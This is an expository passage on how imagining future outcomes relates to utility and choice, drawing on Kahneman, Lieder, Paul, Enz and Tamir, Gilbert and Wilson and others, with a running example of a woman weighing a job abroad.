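In 1997, Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished several things that economists and philosophers have called utility. The examples in the table apply these distinctions to the moderate job.

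| Kind of utility | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision utility | The weight an outcome has in a person's choices | She would give up the moderate job for a bag with 50 winning balls |
| Predicted utility | How good or bad she expects the outcome to feel | She thinks the evenings would be miserable |
| Experienced utility | How good or bad it feels while it lasts | Most evenings turn out to be dull but bearable |
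| Remembered utility | How good or bad it seems to her afterwards | Two years later she tells her brother that it was a fine time |

The utilities that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from lotteries are decision utilities. Bentham, who wrote of pleasure and pain, was concerned with experienced utility. Pollock is in effect concerned with it too, since he measures the value of a course of events by adding up situation-liking over time.

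The simulationist account connects these kinds. The woman's memories of earlier trips help to shape the evening she imagines. Imagining it makes her feel something now, she takes this feeling as a sign of how the real evenings would feel, and this prediction influences how many winning balls she asks for. Any of these steps can go wrong. Kahneman and his colleagues showed how memory can mislead in an experiment where people held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, the same people did this for a minute and then kept the hand in for another half minute while the water became slightly less cold. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and some extra. They seem to have relied on their memories of the trials, and they remembered the one with the milder ending as less bad.

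Predicted utility would fully determine decision utility only if people cared about nothing but how they would feel. The woman wants the successful job partly for her parents' sake, and she would want them to have good care even if she never saw the difference it made. Vogt avoids this restriction by using "like" broadly, to cover enjoying an option, finding that it fits one's values, and being able to endorse it on reflection. The simulationist account then applies to more preferences, but the response it relies on becomes partly a judgement, which the woman can make only if she already has some values.

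### Whether desire comes first

On the rival view, desires exist before any imagining and direct it. A thirsty person wants water without first simulating a drink. The woman imagines an evening alone, rather than the colour of the bus tickets, because she already wants company and suspects that she would lack it. In Vogt's example of how desire shapes what a person can imagine, someone asks herself whether a friend could have betrayed her. If she loves and trusts the friend, she may be unable to picture it, but if she fears betrayal, she may immediately picture the worst. Likewise, a person who badly wants to go abroad may imagine the café full of colleagues and never the empty flat. Her simulation would then seem to confirm the desire that shaped it.

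The response also needs an explanation. Vogt notes that people imagine their options against a background of existing likes, dislikes, habits and commitments. If the woman did not care about company, imagining the quiet flat would leave her unmoved. A defender of the belief-desire model can conclude that imagining only helps the woman work out what would happen and whether it would satisfy her desires.

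This argument is strong against the claim that simulation creates preferences from nothing, but Paul and colleagues do not make that claim. It is weaker against the more limited claim that simulation produces preferences between whole futures. The woman may have long wanted to have company, do interesting work and be near her parents, without having a settled view on how much company she would give up for a given amount of interesting work. Pollock's point about memory applies here, since nobody could store all these comparisons in advance. What exists before imagining also need not be a desire. On Pollock's theory, the most basic attitudes are dispositions to like or dislike one's situation, some of which respond to bodily states such as hunger and fatigue. A person can have such a disposition for years before anything activates it, and only then come to want what it makes her like.

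If imagining an option changed what people chose while their beliefs about it stayed the same, that would count against putting desire first. The effect that Enz and Tamir describe isn't clearly such a case, because they think imagining a future makes it seem more plausible. Suppose that picturing the successful job raises the woman's credence in it from 0.5 to 0.55 and lowers her credence in the lonely return from 0.2 to 0.15. The expected utility of going rises from 0.65 to 0.7, although she wants each outcome exactly as much as before. Someone who saw only that she had become keener to go couldn't tell whether imagining the job had changed what she wanted or what she expected.

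## Turning imagined responses into expected utilities

After imagining her four possible futures, the woman has four responses but no utilities yet. An imagined choice of the kind Paul and colleagues describe, such as taking a red pill instead of a blue one, shows which option she prefers but not by how much. Feelings seem a more promising source of utilities because they come in degrees. Imagining the successful job cheers her far more than imagining the moderate one, so she could put numbers on these feelings and use them as utilities.

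### Ratings and their squares

Suppose she rates each imagined future from 0 to 10 by how good it feels. The last column of the table squares her ratings.

| Outcome | Probability if she goes | Rating | Rating squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| It goes well | 0.5 | 9 | 81 |
| It goes moderately | 0.3 | 6 | 36 |
| Lonely return | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| Weighted average for going | | 6.7 | 52.1 |
| Life at home | | 7 | 49 |

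Staying has the higher expected utility if she uses her ratings as they are, but going does if she squares each rating first. Squaring keeps the four outcomes in the same order, so if only the order of her ratings has meaning, she has no reason to prefer one calculation to the other.

People may not use a ten-point scale evenly. If she is reluctant to give anything a 9, the step from 7 to 9 may represent a much larger difference in feeling than the step from 5 to 7. The squares of her ratings would then reflect her feelings more accurately than the ratings themselves.

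Real ratings show the same problem. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, asked forty students in Basel how much extra they would pay for a drug without a given side effect, and how upset they would be to suffer it, on a scale from 1 to 10. The median payments were 50 francs for memory loss, 20 for dizziness and 10 for fever. The average ratings were 9.50, 7.15 and 5.03, which are in the same order but spaced differently. A drug with a 40% chance of memory loss and a 60% chance of fever has an expected rating of about 6.8, so it looks better than certain dizziness, but in francs it looks worse, at 26 against 20. The two measures can't both be right about this drug, though francs aren't the correct scale either, for Bernoulli's reasons.

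Lotteries can test whether the woman's ratings form an interval scale. If they do, the moderate job lies four sevenths of the way from the lonely return (2) to the successful job (9), and life at home lies five sevenths of the way. She should then want 57 winning balls out of a hundred to give up the moderate job and 71 to give up life at home. When the friend asked, she wanted only 50 and 60. If she maximizes expected utility, her ratings therefore put both middle outcomes too high, which is why they favour staying when the lotteries favoured going.

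The mismatch may arise because she uses the rating scale unevenly. She may also want the successful job partly for her parents' sake, which would affect her choices among lotteries more than it would affect how an imagined evening feels. Or she may weight risks in Buchak's way, in which case the numbers of balls aren't her utilities either. To check the second possibility, the friend could ask her to rate how much she wants each future, all things considered, instead of how good it feels.

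Lotteries can also supply the scale that the ratings lack. Her answers so far pair a rating of 2 with a utility of 0, 6 with 0.5, 7 with 0.6 and 9 with 1. If she imagines a similar job two hours from her parents and rates it 8, a straight line between the last two points gives it a utility of 0.8. One more question about the bag would show whether the line is roughly right. A few lotteries could convert many ratings this way, provided she uses the rating scale the same way each time.

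She would still have to imagine the outcomes, because she can't say how many balls would make her give up the moderate job without some idea of what that job would be like for her. She learns something about an outcome from her imagined response to it, and choosing between lotteries makes her compare the sizes of the differences between outcomes.

### Averaging a few imagined futures

The probabilities she has been using to weight her responses may already be reflected in how often she imagines each outcome. Suppose she imagines taking the job many times, and each kind of future comes to mind in proportion to how likely she thinks it is. About half of the imagined futures are then successes, and the average of her responses approaches the expected utility without any multiplication. Statisticians call this method sampling. With it, simulation could produce the expected utility itself as well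 as the utilities that go into it.

The average is unreliable if she imagines only a few futures. With her original utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the three outcomes abroad, going has an expected utility of 0.65, which is better than 0.6 for home. But if she imagines a single future, she will favour going only if it is the successful job, which is half the time. With three futures, she favours going if at least two are successes (probability 0.5), or if one is a success and the other two are moderate (0.135), so she chooses correctly 63.5% of the time. Five futures are no improvement, since she chooses correctly 62% of the time if she tosses a coin when the average equals 0.6. She would have to imagine roughly 170 futures to be right 95% of the time.

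A mistake would matter little here, since going is better by only 0.05. She can also easily avoid it by imagining each of the three outcomes once and weighting her responses by her credences, which gives exactly 0.65. Sampling is more useful when there are too many futures to list, as with a broad outcome like "it goes moderately".

Some evidence suggests that minds work this way. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, point out that animals choosing repeatedly between two options tend to pick each roughly in proportion to how often it yields a reward. An animal would do this if it simulated one outcome and acted on the result. People do the same when little is at stake, but as the stakes rise they move towards always choosing the better option, perhaps because they run more simulations. This evidence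 is only suggestive, because a habit of repeating whatever was last rewarded could produce a similar pattern without any imagining.

### Imagining the extremes more often

Sampling in proportion to probability works badly when an unlikely outcome is very bad. In Lieder and colleagues' example, a player of Russian roulette has a 5/6 chance of a small thrill, worth 1, and a 1/6 chance of death, worth −1,000,000,000. Someone who imagines one round will probably imagine surviving it, and will play. To refuse at least 99.99% of the time, he would have to imagine 51 rounds. If the chance of disaster is one in a million, as it might be when riding a motorcycle without a helmet, he would need almost 700,000 simulations to have an even chance of imagining the disaster.

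Their solution is importance sampling, a method from statistics. The decision-maker imagines some outcomes more often than they would occur and corrects for this afterwards. Let Δu be the utility an outcome gains or loses compared with not performing the act, p its probability, and q the probability that she imagines it. Each imagined outcome gets a weight *w* = p/q, and the estimate of the act's expected gain is

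(*w*₁Δu₁ + … + *w*ₛΔuₛ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₛ)

for *s* imagined outcomes. An outcome that she imagines twice as often as its probability warrants thus counts for half as much each time.

Each choice of q gives a different estimate, and the best one has the smallest average squared error. This error is the estimate's squared bias (how far off it is on average) plus its variance (how much it jumps around). As *s* grows, the squared bias shrinks in proportion to 1/*s*² and the variance only in proportion to 1/*s*, so the variance soon matters more. The q that minimizes the variance is proportional to p × |Δu − E|, where E is the act's expected gain. Among equally probable outcomes, she should therefore imagine an outcome more often the further its gain lies from E, in either direction.

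E is the number she is trying to find, so Lieder and colleagues suggest substituting the average result of similar past decisions, or zero if there are none. With zero, q is proportional to p × |Δu|. Each weight is then proportional to 1/|Δu|, so every imagined outcome adds either +1 or −1 to the top line of the formula. To choose between two acts, she only has to count the imagined outcomes in which each act does better.

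In Russian roulette, death now comes to mind in more than 99.99% of simulations, so one simulation is enough. The resulting estimate is about six times too pessimistic, but it still leads to the right decision.

The method can also make a person more likely to take a good gamble. In another example, she can take $1 for certain or a ticket that wins $99 one time in ten and otherwise costs her $1. Winning beats the certain dollar by $98 and losing falls short of it by $2, so she should imagine wins and losses in the ratio 0.1 × 98 to 0.9 × 2, which makes about 84% of the imagined draws wins. If she imagines two draws, picks the option that does better in more of them, and tosses a coin for ties, she chooses the ticket 84% of the time. With ordinary sampling, she would imagine wins only as often as they occur and average the two results, and she would choose the ticket 19% of the time.

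For the job abroad, the gains and losses compared with staying at home are as follows.

| Outcome | Probability | Gain over home | Probability × size of gain | Share of imagined futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It goes well | 0.5 | +0.4 | 0.20 | 57% |
| It goes moderately | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.03 | 9% |
| Lonely return | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.12 | 34% |

She hardly needs to imagine the moderate job, because it is close to what she has now. With one imagined future, she chooses correctly 57% of the time instead of 50%. With three, she is right 61% of the time, slightly less than the 63.5% she gets with ordinary sampling. Oversampling does little for her because none of her outcomes is extreme.

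Leaving out the correction can reverse the decision. Suppose a flight is worth 1 if it is safe and −100,000 if it crashes, and the chance of a crash is one in a million. Flying then has an expected gain of about 0.9. Under the rule, the traveller imagines a crash in about one of every eleven simulations. If he applies the correction by counting the simulations for and against flying, he will nearly always fly. If he instead averages how the simulations make him feel, the average is about −9,000 and he doesn't fly.

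Lieder and colleagues tested whether people overestimate the frequency of extreme events, which their model predicts because it allows for some bias even after the correction. They asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, and how extreme each event was, from 0 to 100. They excluded 22 people who failed attention checks. The rest overestimated murders by a factor of 159 and suicides by a factor of 9, but underestimated headaches by 4% and moves to a new flat by 52%. Across the events, the rank correlation between extremity and relative overestimation was 0.46. They used ranks because the extremity ratings, like the woman's 9, 6 and 2, might not form a ratio scale.

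Across individual judgements, the correlation between extremity and overestimation was only 0.14, and extremity may not be the cause. Murder is much rarer than headaches, and someone guessing a very small number has more room to guess too high than too low. The media also report murders far more than headaches, and earlier research had linked media coverage to overestimation. The mathematical argument shows how a mind with little time ought to imagine outcomes. The experiment is consistent with people imagining them that way, but doesn't establish that they do.

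### When a vivid outcome hides its probability

If a person's feeling about an uncertain prospect depends mainly on how vivid the outcome is, and hardly on how likely it is, she can't infer the prospect's expected utility from that feeling.

Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001) that this happens with outcomes that arouse strong feelings. In their first study, 40 people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. When both were certain, 35% chose the kiss. When each had only a 1% chance, 70% did. Like the common ratio effect, this pattern conflicts with expected utility theory, under which reducing both chances by the same proportion should not change which option people prefer. Rottenstreich and Hsee suggested that people find even a small chance of a kiss exciting, but treat a small chance of $50 as a small amount of money.

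The result did not replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), which repeated well-known experiments with large international samples, put the same choice to 7,218 people. It found that 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result. The replication deserves far more weight because the original study had only 40 participants, which left the size of the effect very uncertain.

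Pachur and colleagues used a better design, which compared each person's choices about feelings with the same person's choices about money. After the students had priced the side effects, they chose between pairs of drugs, and also between pairs of money losses that matched their own prices. For example, a student who would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia might see these two problems:

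- a drug with a 15% chance of fever, or one with a 10% chance of insomnia
- a 15% chance of losing 20 francs, or a 10% chance of losing 25

In both problems the second option has the lower expected loss, 2.50 francs against 3. The students chose the option with the better expected value in 61.0% of the money problems but 49.4% of the drug problems. On average they reversed their choice between matching problems 46.4% of the time. A second study found a similar gap with pleasant outcomes, such as a hotel room with a sea view. In a third study, which recorded the information people looked at, they paid less attention to probabilities when the outcomes were side effects.

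The choices alone would not prove much, because someone who picked drugs at random would choose the better one half the time, almost exactly as often as the students did. A price may also be a poor measure of how much a student minds insomnia, since Lichtenstein and Slovic found that prices and choices conflict even for bets on money. Pachur and colleagues allowed for both objections. Their statistical models could classify a person as guessing, and the results were very similar when the students' ratings of how upset they would be replaced the prices. The record of what people looked at is stronger evidence, because random choice or inaccurate prices would not make people look less at probabilities.

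Other experiments used outcomes that participants actually had to undergo. *Money does not stink* matched each unpleasant odour to the amount the person would pay to avoid it, and reports that people were less sensitive to probability when choosing between odours than when choosing between the matching monetary losses. But in *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) had people choose between lotteries over electric shocks and found that they distorted the probabilities about as much as participants in earlier studies. Strong feelings therefore do not always blunt sensitivity to probability, and the evidence that they do is better for matched comparisons within one person than for the original kiss experiment.

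Suter, Pachur and Hertwig's *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice* distinguishes two explanations for this blunting. People may distort probabilities more when the outcomes arouse feelings, or they may ignore them. If the woman treats a 0.2 chance of the lonely return as if it were 0.3, and lowers the chance of the successful job by the same amount, going scores 0.55 and she stays. She also stays if she ignores probabilities and compares only the worst outcome of each option. The explanations predict different choices if the employer guarantees her a way back and the chance of a lonely return falls to one in a hundred. She would probably now go if she only distorts probabilities, but she would still stay if she ignores them, since the worst outcome is the same.

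### When imagining makes an outcome seem likelier

Imagination can also affect the probabilities people assign to outcomes. Enz and Tamir cite several earlier experiments to support their claim that imagining a future makes it more plausible. In one from 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked people to imagine catching a disease. Doing so made people think they were more likely to catch it if its symptoms were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. Karl Szpunar and Daniel Schacter reported in 2013 that repeatedly imagining an event made it seem more plausible if it was emotional, but not if it was neutral. Imagining a childhood event can similarly make people more confident that it took place.

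These effects would vary across the woman's outcomes. She has cooked for one before, so she can easily picture the empty flat, but she may struggle to picture the successful job because she has never met her future colleagues. If Sherman's result applies here, trying equally hard to imagine both outcomes will raise her credence in the lonely return and lower her credence in success. A shift of five percentage points from success to the lonely return would be enough to make going no better than staying.

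An upsetting outcome can therefore count more than once in her decision, because it makes her feel worse, comes to mind more often, and seems more likely once she has imagined it. Only the first of these effects belongs in the outcome's utility. If she chooses by her overall feeling about going, she can't tell how much of that feeling comes from each effect.

The remedy is to estimate the two inputs separately. She can estimate the probabilities before she imagines anything, for example from records of how many of the firm's foreign recruits left within a year. She can then imagine each outcome as if it were certain, note her response, and ignore the outcome's probability until she does the calculation. She should imagine life at home in the same way, because people also become more likely to choose an option once they have imagined it, according to *Imagine Before You Decide*, by Enz and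 Tamir.

This procedure requires explicit probabilities, and the main attraction of sampling was that she didn't need them. It also doesn't suit choices with too many outcomes to list. But it is the safer method for a decision with three or four broad outcomes and weeks to think.

### Whether responses share a unit

If the woman goes abroad, her brother will have to look after their parents alone. To find out how much this matters to her own preference, she can include his burden in the outcomes and ask herself how many winning balls she would want. She can do this without comparing his utilities with hers. If she wants to give his interests the same weight as her own, she does need that comparison, and lotteries can't provide it because they don't determine the unit for each person's utilities.

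Harsanyi thought that people solve this problem by what he called imaginative empathy. To judge how bad the burden would be for her brother, she imagines being in his position with his tastes instead of her own. She might hate giving up her evenings, but he rarely goes out, so he might mind less. Harsanyi justified this method by assuming that people are similar underneath. Once she has allowed for differences in taste, upbringing and so on, she may suppose that his basic reactions would be much like hers.

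In *Simulation and interpersonal utility* (1995), Goldman connected this idea with his simulation theory of other minds. According to Rossi's *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered* (2014), Goldman claimed that ordinary people compare utilities by simulation and that simulation is a reliable way to do it.

Simulation seems to provide a common unit. The woman imagines being in her brother's situation with his tastes, and has a response. She then does the same for her own situation. Because both responses occur in her, she can compare them as she compares any two of her own feelings.

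But the comparison is correct only if the same inputs would produce equally strong responses in him. If he feels everything twice as intensely as she does, his preferences, including those among lotteries, could still be exactly as she predicts, because doubling all of someone's utilities changes none of his choices. So predicting his choices correctly shows that she has his tastes right, but not the strength of his feelings. She would need other evidence for that, such as how similar their nervous systems are, or how he looks and sleeps when he is unhappy.

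Rossi focuses on the second of Goldman's claims, that simulation is reliable. After updating Goldman's account to fit his later theory, Rossi concludes that under certain conditions there may be room for a scientifically acceptable solution. This still depends on the similarity that Harsanyi assumed, which is plausible for a brother and sister but less so for people whose lives or bodies differ a great deal. She would also find it harder to get the inputs right for such people.

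The same difficulty can arise when one person rates outcomes at different times. Suppose the woman rated an evening alone at 3 when she was a student and rates a similar evening at 5 today. She may mind solitude less than she did, or she may have lived through worse evenings since and now keep the low numbers for those. Lieder and colleagues assume that a similar change of scale happens even within a short time. They suppose that the brain divides the value of each outcome by the range of values in the current context, because neurons can fire only so fast.

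If they are right, she should imagine all the outcomes in one sitting, so that she divides their values by the same range and keeps their proportions. Suppose she imagines only versions of life at home one night, with values from 0.5 to 0.7. The range is 0.2, so life as it is now, at 0.6, registers as 0.6/0.2 = 3. The next night she imagines the job abroad, with values from 0 to 1. The range is 1, so the successful job registers as 1/1 = 1. If she compares the responses from the two nights, her current life seems three times as good as the successful job, although its value is lower.

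Imagining everything in one sitting also gives her present and future feelings a common unit, as simulating her brother did for his feelings and hers. She can imagine the first lonely winter, then the settled third year, and compare her responses. She has more reason to trust this comparison than the one with her brother, since she will keep the same nervous system and much of the same character. But both responses belong to the person she is now. If two years abroad would make her feel solitude less strongly, or company more, she has to allow for that change when she imagines the third year, and she can't yet check whether she has allowed enough.

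## Experiments on imagination, prediction and choice

The woman can't compare the third year she imagines with the real one before she decides, but she can look at how well imagining the future has worked for other people. Psychologists have tested whether imagining an outcome changes people's choices, how closely the responses people predict match the ones they later have, and whether people who cannot imagine their futures still have preferences about them.

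### Choosing the option one has imagined

*Imagine Before You Decide*, published in 2025, reports six studies of whether imagining an option makes people choose it. The first followed adults who had a personal decision coming up. At a follow-up a week later, people were more likely to choose the options they had imagined more often. This could mean that people imagine what they already want, so in the next two studies the researchers told people which option to imagine. They found a small but statistically significant increase in the chance that people would choose that option.

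The last three studies were laboratory experiments with options that people had initially liked equally. Students who imagined one of two snacks were more likely to pick that snack to eat, and adults who imagined one of two online videos were more likely to watch that video.

If imagining a successful job makes a person keener to go, she may only have become more confident of success. The snack choice helps with this problem, which was left over from the dispute about whether desire comes first. A student gets whichever snack he picks, so imagining one can't make him more likely to receive it. Imagining it must have changed something else, such as how much he wanted the snack or how readily it came to mind. A defender of the belief-desire model could still say that he had worked out more about how the snack would taste.

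Enz and Tamir think ease of recall is part of the explanation. In memory experiments, people who study a list of fruits and then practise recalling apples and grapes find it harder to remember oranges and pears afterwards. Imagining one future may similarly make others harder to imagine. People also tend to first imagine the options that already seem most promising, which makes those options more attractive still. If the woman pictures going abroad first because the offer is exciting, she may picture it again the next day because it has become easier to picture.

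These results support the claim that simulation causes preferences and weaken the claim that it reveals existing ones. If a person valued two options equally before the simulation and prefers one afterwards, the preference is new. She has no new reason for it if the only change is that the option comes to mind more easily. But a small effect on nearly equal options does not imply that imagination determines most choices.

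Imagining the lonely return dismays the woman, which should put her off going. But *Imagine Before You Decide* says that people who imagine a bad option may still become more likely to choose it, so imagining the return could also make her more likely to go. Imagining life at home as well may not cancel this effect, since the article does not establish whether imagining several options affects a decision.

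### Imagined hunger and imagined cookies

In other experiments, people imagine a bodily state instead of an option. Steinmetz, Tausen and Risen (2018) found in *Mental Simulation of Visceral States Affects Preferences and Behavior* that people who imagined being cold or hungry came to prefer things that suit a cold or hungry person. The table's descriptions of the designs come from *Imagining bodily states, like feeling full, can affect our future preferences* (Young, 2017).

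| People | What they imagined | What they then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 119 | Being in a picture of a very cold or very hot place, for 30 seconds | After the cold pictures, more of them preferred warming activities such as a hot bath |
| 300 | Being hot, cold, hungry or full, for 60 seconds without pictures | After imagining hunger, more of them preferred a restaurant date to a film |
| 111 | Being hungry or full, for a minute | After imagining being full, they chose smaller portions of popcorn, ice cream or crisps |

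Participants in the first two studies may have guessed the purpose, since the connection between imagining a glacier and then being asked about hot baths is easy to see. Participants in the third study could also have guessed its purpose, but it is better evidence because they expected to receive one of the foods they chose.

Another study by Steinmetz and colleagues found that imagining a state changed what people wanted at that moment but not their general preferences. Real hunger also affects only what people want at the time. If the woman imagines feeling lonely and then wants company, she may have learned only what she would like to do this evening. Before she uses that response as evidence about the next three years, she has to check that she is responding to the imagined life and not to the mood she put herself in.

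Whether imagining an event makes people want it more or less can also depend on which part of it they imagine. In an experiment reported in *Pleasure or Health?*, 65% of the people who imagined eating cookies then chose a chocolate bar, compared with 31.8% of those who imagined having already eaten them (p = 0.032). These percentages fit groups of only about twenty people each, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Young describes earlier research in which people enjoyed peanuts less after looking at pictures of salty foods and rating how much they would enjoy them, as if they had already eaten some. Similarly, someone who imagines having lived in a new city for years may be less drawn to it than someone who imagines arriving there.

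### Becoming more patient

Researchers have done similar work on choices between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. They look for the immediate sum that a person ranks level with a delayed one. In a common model, a sum *A* that arrives after a delay *D* is worth

V = A / (1 + *k*D)

where *k* measures impatience. The table gives the value of €100 to two invented people, with the delay in months.

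| Delay | Impatient person (*k* = 0.1) | Patient person (*k* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | €91 | €98 |
| 4 months | €71 | €93 |
| 1 year | €45 | €81 |
| 5 years | €14 | €45 |

Given a choice between €70 now and €100 in a year, one person takes the €70 and another waits for the €100. The fall in a reward's value as its delay increases is called delay discounting.

Jan Peters and Christian Büchel asked people to choose between money now and more money later, and reminded them of something they had planned for around the time the later money would arrive. *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices* reports that this made people more willing to wait. The review also describes a brain-imaging study by Jason Mitchell and colleagues. Activity in a region at the front of the brain was lower when people imagined enjoying something in the future than when they imagined enjoying it now,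 and people with a smaller drop made more patient choices a week later. That result is only a correlation, whereas Peters and Büchel changed what people thought about.

In *A fragile effect*, Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) say that imagining future events reliably reduces discounting, and test whether remembering past events does too. In their first experiment, remembering reduced discounting when it was measured by the area under a graph of value against delay, but not when it was measured using the formula above. In the second, remembering particular events did no better than a counting task used as a control, and in the third it again failed to reduce discounting. Imagining the future therefore seems to add something that thinking in detail about the past does not reliably provide.

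It is less clear what simulation adds. A person who thinks of her planned holiday when she considers the €100 may come to care more about her future, which would be a change in her preferences. She may also just notice that she will need the money then, which would give her better information but leave her preferences the same. Either explanation would account for the change in her choice.

### The value of pea mousse

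An experiment on food comes closer to the woman's problem, because participants had to value things they had never tried and so could not simply remember liking them. Barron, Dolan and Behrens (2013), in *Online evaluation of novel choices by simultaneous representation of multiple memories*, scanned people's brains while they considered new combinations of familiar foods. *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices* gives tea jelly and pea mousse as examples.

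The researchers used the fact that brain cells usually respond less to something they have just represented. If thinking about tea jelly weakens the response to tea a moment later, some of the same cells were probably active both times. Barron and her colleagues found signs of this in the hippocampus, which is needed for memories of particular events, and in the medial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in evaluating options. They concluded that people imagine a new food by combining separate memories of its ingredients. After the scan, they used an auction that rewarded honest prices, like the one Lichtenstein and Slovic had used for bets, to measure how much each person valued each food.

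This is good evidence that people can construct a value when asked for one. It fits the claim that simulation causes preferences, since people had no stored preference for pea mousse to reveal. But it doesn't show that they needed to imagine the taste in order to choose. They may have added up values for peas and for mousse, as Pollock's theory allows, and imagined the mixture as well. The study also doesn't show whether they would have liked pea mousse as much as they expected.

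The woman has already had some of the experiences that make up the life she is imagining, such as evenings alone and visits to foreign cities. The experiment suggests how she might combine her memories of them into a prediction. The prediction's accuracy depends on whether the experiences affect one another, as the pickle affected the ice cream, and she may not be able to learn that from her memories of each one separately.

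### What people said they had learned

*Modal Prospection* reports a survey that asked people directly about big choices. Paul and colleagues presented ten imaginary offers to 500 American adults, recruited through an online work platform, and 365 philosophers, recruited through social media. One offer was to travel the universe with friendly aliens and never return or contact anyone on Earth. Others were to become a vampire, or to get an implant that adds a new sense but removes taste. The researchers chose bizarre offers over ordinary ones, such as a job in a foreign country, so that people would work out an answer instead of recalling one.

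On average, the American adults accepted 4.1 of the ten offers and the philosophers 3.8. Most were confident in their choices, and among those who refused an offer, the median confidence was 96 out of 100 for the general sample and 80 for the philosophers. About 75% of the general sample and 53% of the philosophers said they had learned something about themselves from the survey. Some found that they valued personal relationships more than they had thought, or were more conservative than they had expected. People were as likely to report learning something after refusing an offer as after accepting one.

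Paul and colleagues use this to argue that people lack direct access to what drives their choices. If someone is certain that a friend will go with the aliens, she learns nothing when the friend goes. If she is only fairly sure, the friend's decision either surprises her or makes her surer. The same should hold when she predicts her own choice. If she could read her values directly, she would learn nothing from imagining the aliens' offer, so if she does learn something, she cannot have had direct access.

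The argument is sound within its limits, but the percentages are weak evidence that anyone learned anything true. A person who answers "I'd go" may conclude that she is adventurous and still stay at home if a spaceship arrives. Paul and her colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that some people may use a hypothetical answer to persuade themselves that they have a quality they admire. The survey had no data on later behaviour to check the answers against. It also asked people what they had learned, which invites them to think of something.

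The percentages also depend on the researchers' judgement of whether each free-text answer showed that the person had learned something. They tended to count unclear cases as no learning, so the share who would claim to have learned something may be higher. The survey also did not test whether simulation was responsible. It had no comparison group that considered the offers without imagining them, and a person could discover that she values her family by listing reasons for staying. Some people reported learning nothing because they had already thought about such offers in detail. Paul and her colleagues take this as a sign that performing the simulation matters, but these people would also have learned nothing new if they had done their earlier thinking in words.

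The respondents' guesses about one another were off by about 20% on average, and their own choices influenced those guesses. In the general sample, 28% would have gone with the aliens. Those who would go guessed that about half of other people would too, while those who would stay guessed that about 30% would go. This fits the idea that people predict others by imagining what they would do themselves, though they might also treat their own answer as one piece of evidence about other people.

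### Predicting a change of taste

People can learn about themselves from an imagined response only if their real response would be similar. In 1992 Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell tested this with an experience that was easy to imagine. People predicted how their liking for a food and a piece of music would change, then ate the food while listening to the music every day for more than a week. There was almost no correlation between the changes they predicted and the changes they reported.

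The experiment used yogurt and ice cream, which matter much less than a career. The failure is more striking because the participants knew the food, the place and the time of day, and didn't have to imagine an unfamiliar city. They could predict that they would enjoy ice cream more than plain yogurt, but not how eating the same food repeatedly would change how much they liked it.

The woman's prediction about her first evening alone may therefore be much better than her prediction about the hundredth. If she imagines the first and uses her response as the value of the whole outcome, she assumes that her liking will stay the same. This result weakens the claim that an imagined response justifies a preference about a long future. It doesn't weaken the claim that imagined responses cause preferences, since people can form a preference from a wrong prediction.

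### Feelings about an event and feelings in general

Gilbert and Wilson, who wrote that people "prefeel" future pleasures and pains, also studied the accuracy of such predictions, which psychologists call affective forecasts. In a 1998 article, they and several colleagues compared how happy assistant professors expected to be after getting or being denied tenure with how happy former colleagues were after their own tenure decisions. Those denied tenure were happier than the assistant professors expected to be if denied, and not much less happy than those who got it. Because the study compared different people, it could not show how wrong any one professor's prediction was. Other studies that followed the same people before and after an event found similar errors.

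They offered two explanations. One is that people forget how good they are at making sense of bad news and recovering from it. The other is that they concentrate on the event and leave out the rest of life. In one experiment, students predicted how they would feel after their university's football team won or lost. Those who had first described what else they would be doing in the days after the match made less extreme predictions. The second explanation suggests that the woman could easily improve her simulation by imagining a whole week abroad, with work, shopping and telephone calls home. The evenings she spends alone should then take up about as much of the simulation as they would of a real week.

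Linda Levine, Heather Lench and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of the error comes from the wording of the questions. Suppose a researcher asks the woman how she will feel, in general, in her first winter abroad. She may take this to mean how she will feel about being alone, and answer 3 out of 10. When winter comes, the researcher asks how she is feeling in general, without mentioning loneliness. She is having a good day at work and answers 6. Her prediction appears to be off by three points, but if the researcher had asked her then how she felt about being alone, she might have answered 3, as she predicted.

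Levine and her colleagues found in studies of an election and an exam that people accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about the event. People overestimated when they were asked beforehand how they would feel in general and were later asked how they felt, with no mention of the event. Most people thought the first question was about their feelings about the event, and explaining it more clearly reduced the error. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the overestimation was real and that other studies had found it even with specific questions.

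In 2019 Lench, Levine and colleagues ran larger studies with 643 students waiting for an exam grade and 706 Americans before a presidential election. People predicted how intense their emotion would be more accurately than how often they would feel it or what their mood would be. The error in predicted mood grew as time passed after the event.

If this is right, people can often predict how they will feel while thinking about an event, but they overestimate how much they will think about it. The wording dispute therefore affects what psychologists should conclude about emotional self-knowledge more than it affects the woman's decision. Her utilities are for whole outcomes, so if she correctly predicts that being alone will feel like a 3 and then gives the entire moderate job a 3, she undervalues the job. She also needs to know how much of her life the evenings alone will affect.

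### Failing to predict one's own choice

The psychologist Ellen Langer sold lottery tickets for a dollar each, letting some buyers pick their ticket and handing one to the others. Picking a ticket didn't make it more likely to win, but when someone later offered to buy the tickets back, people who had picked their own asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

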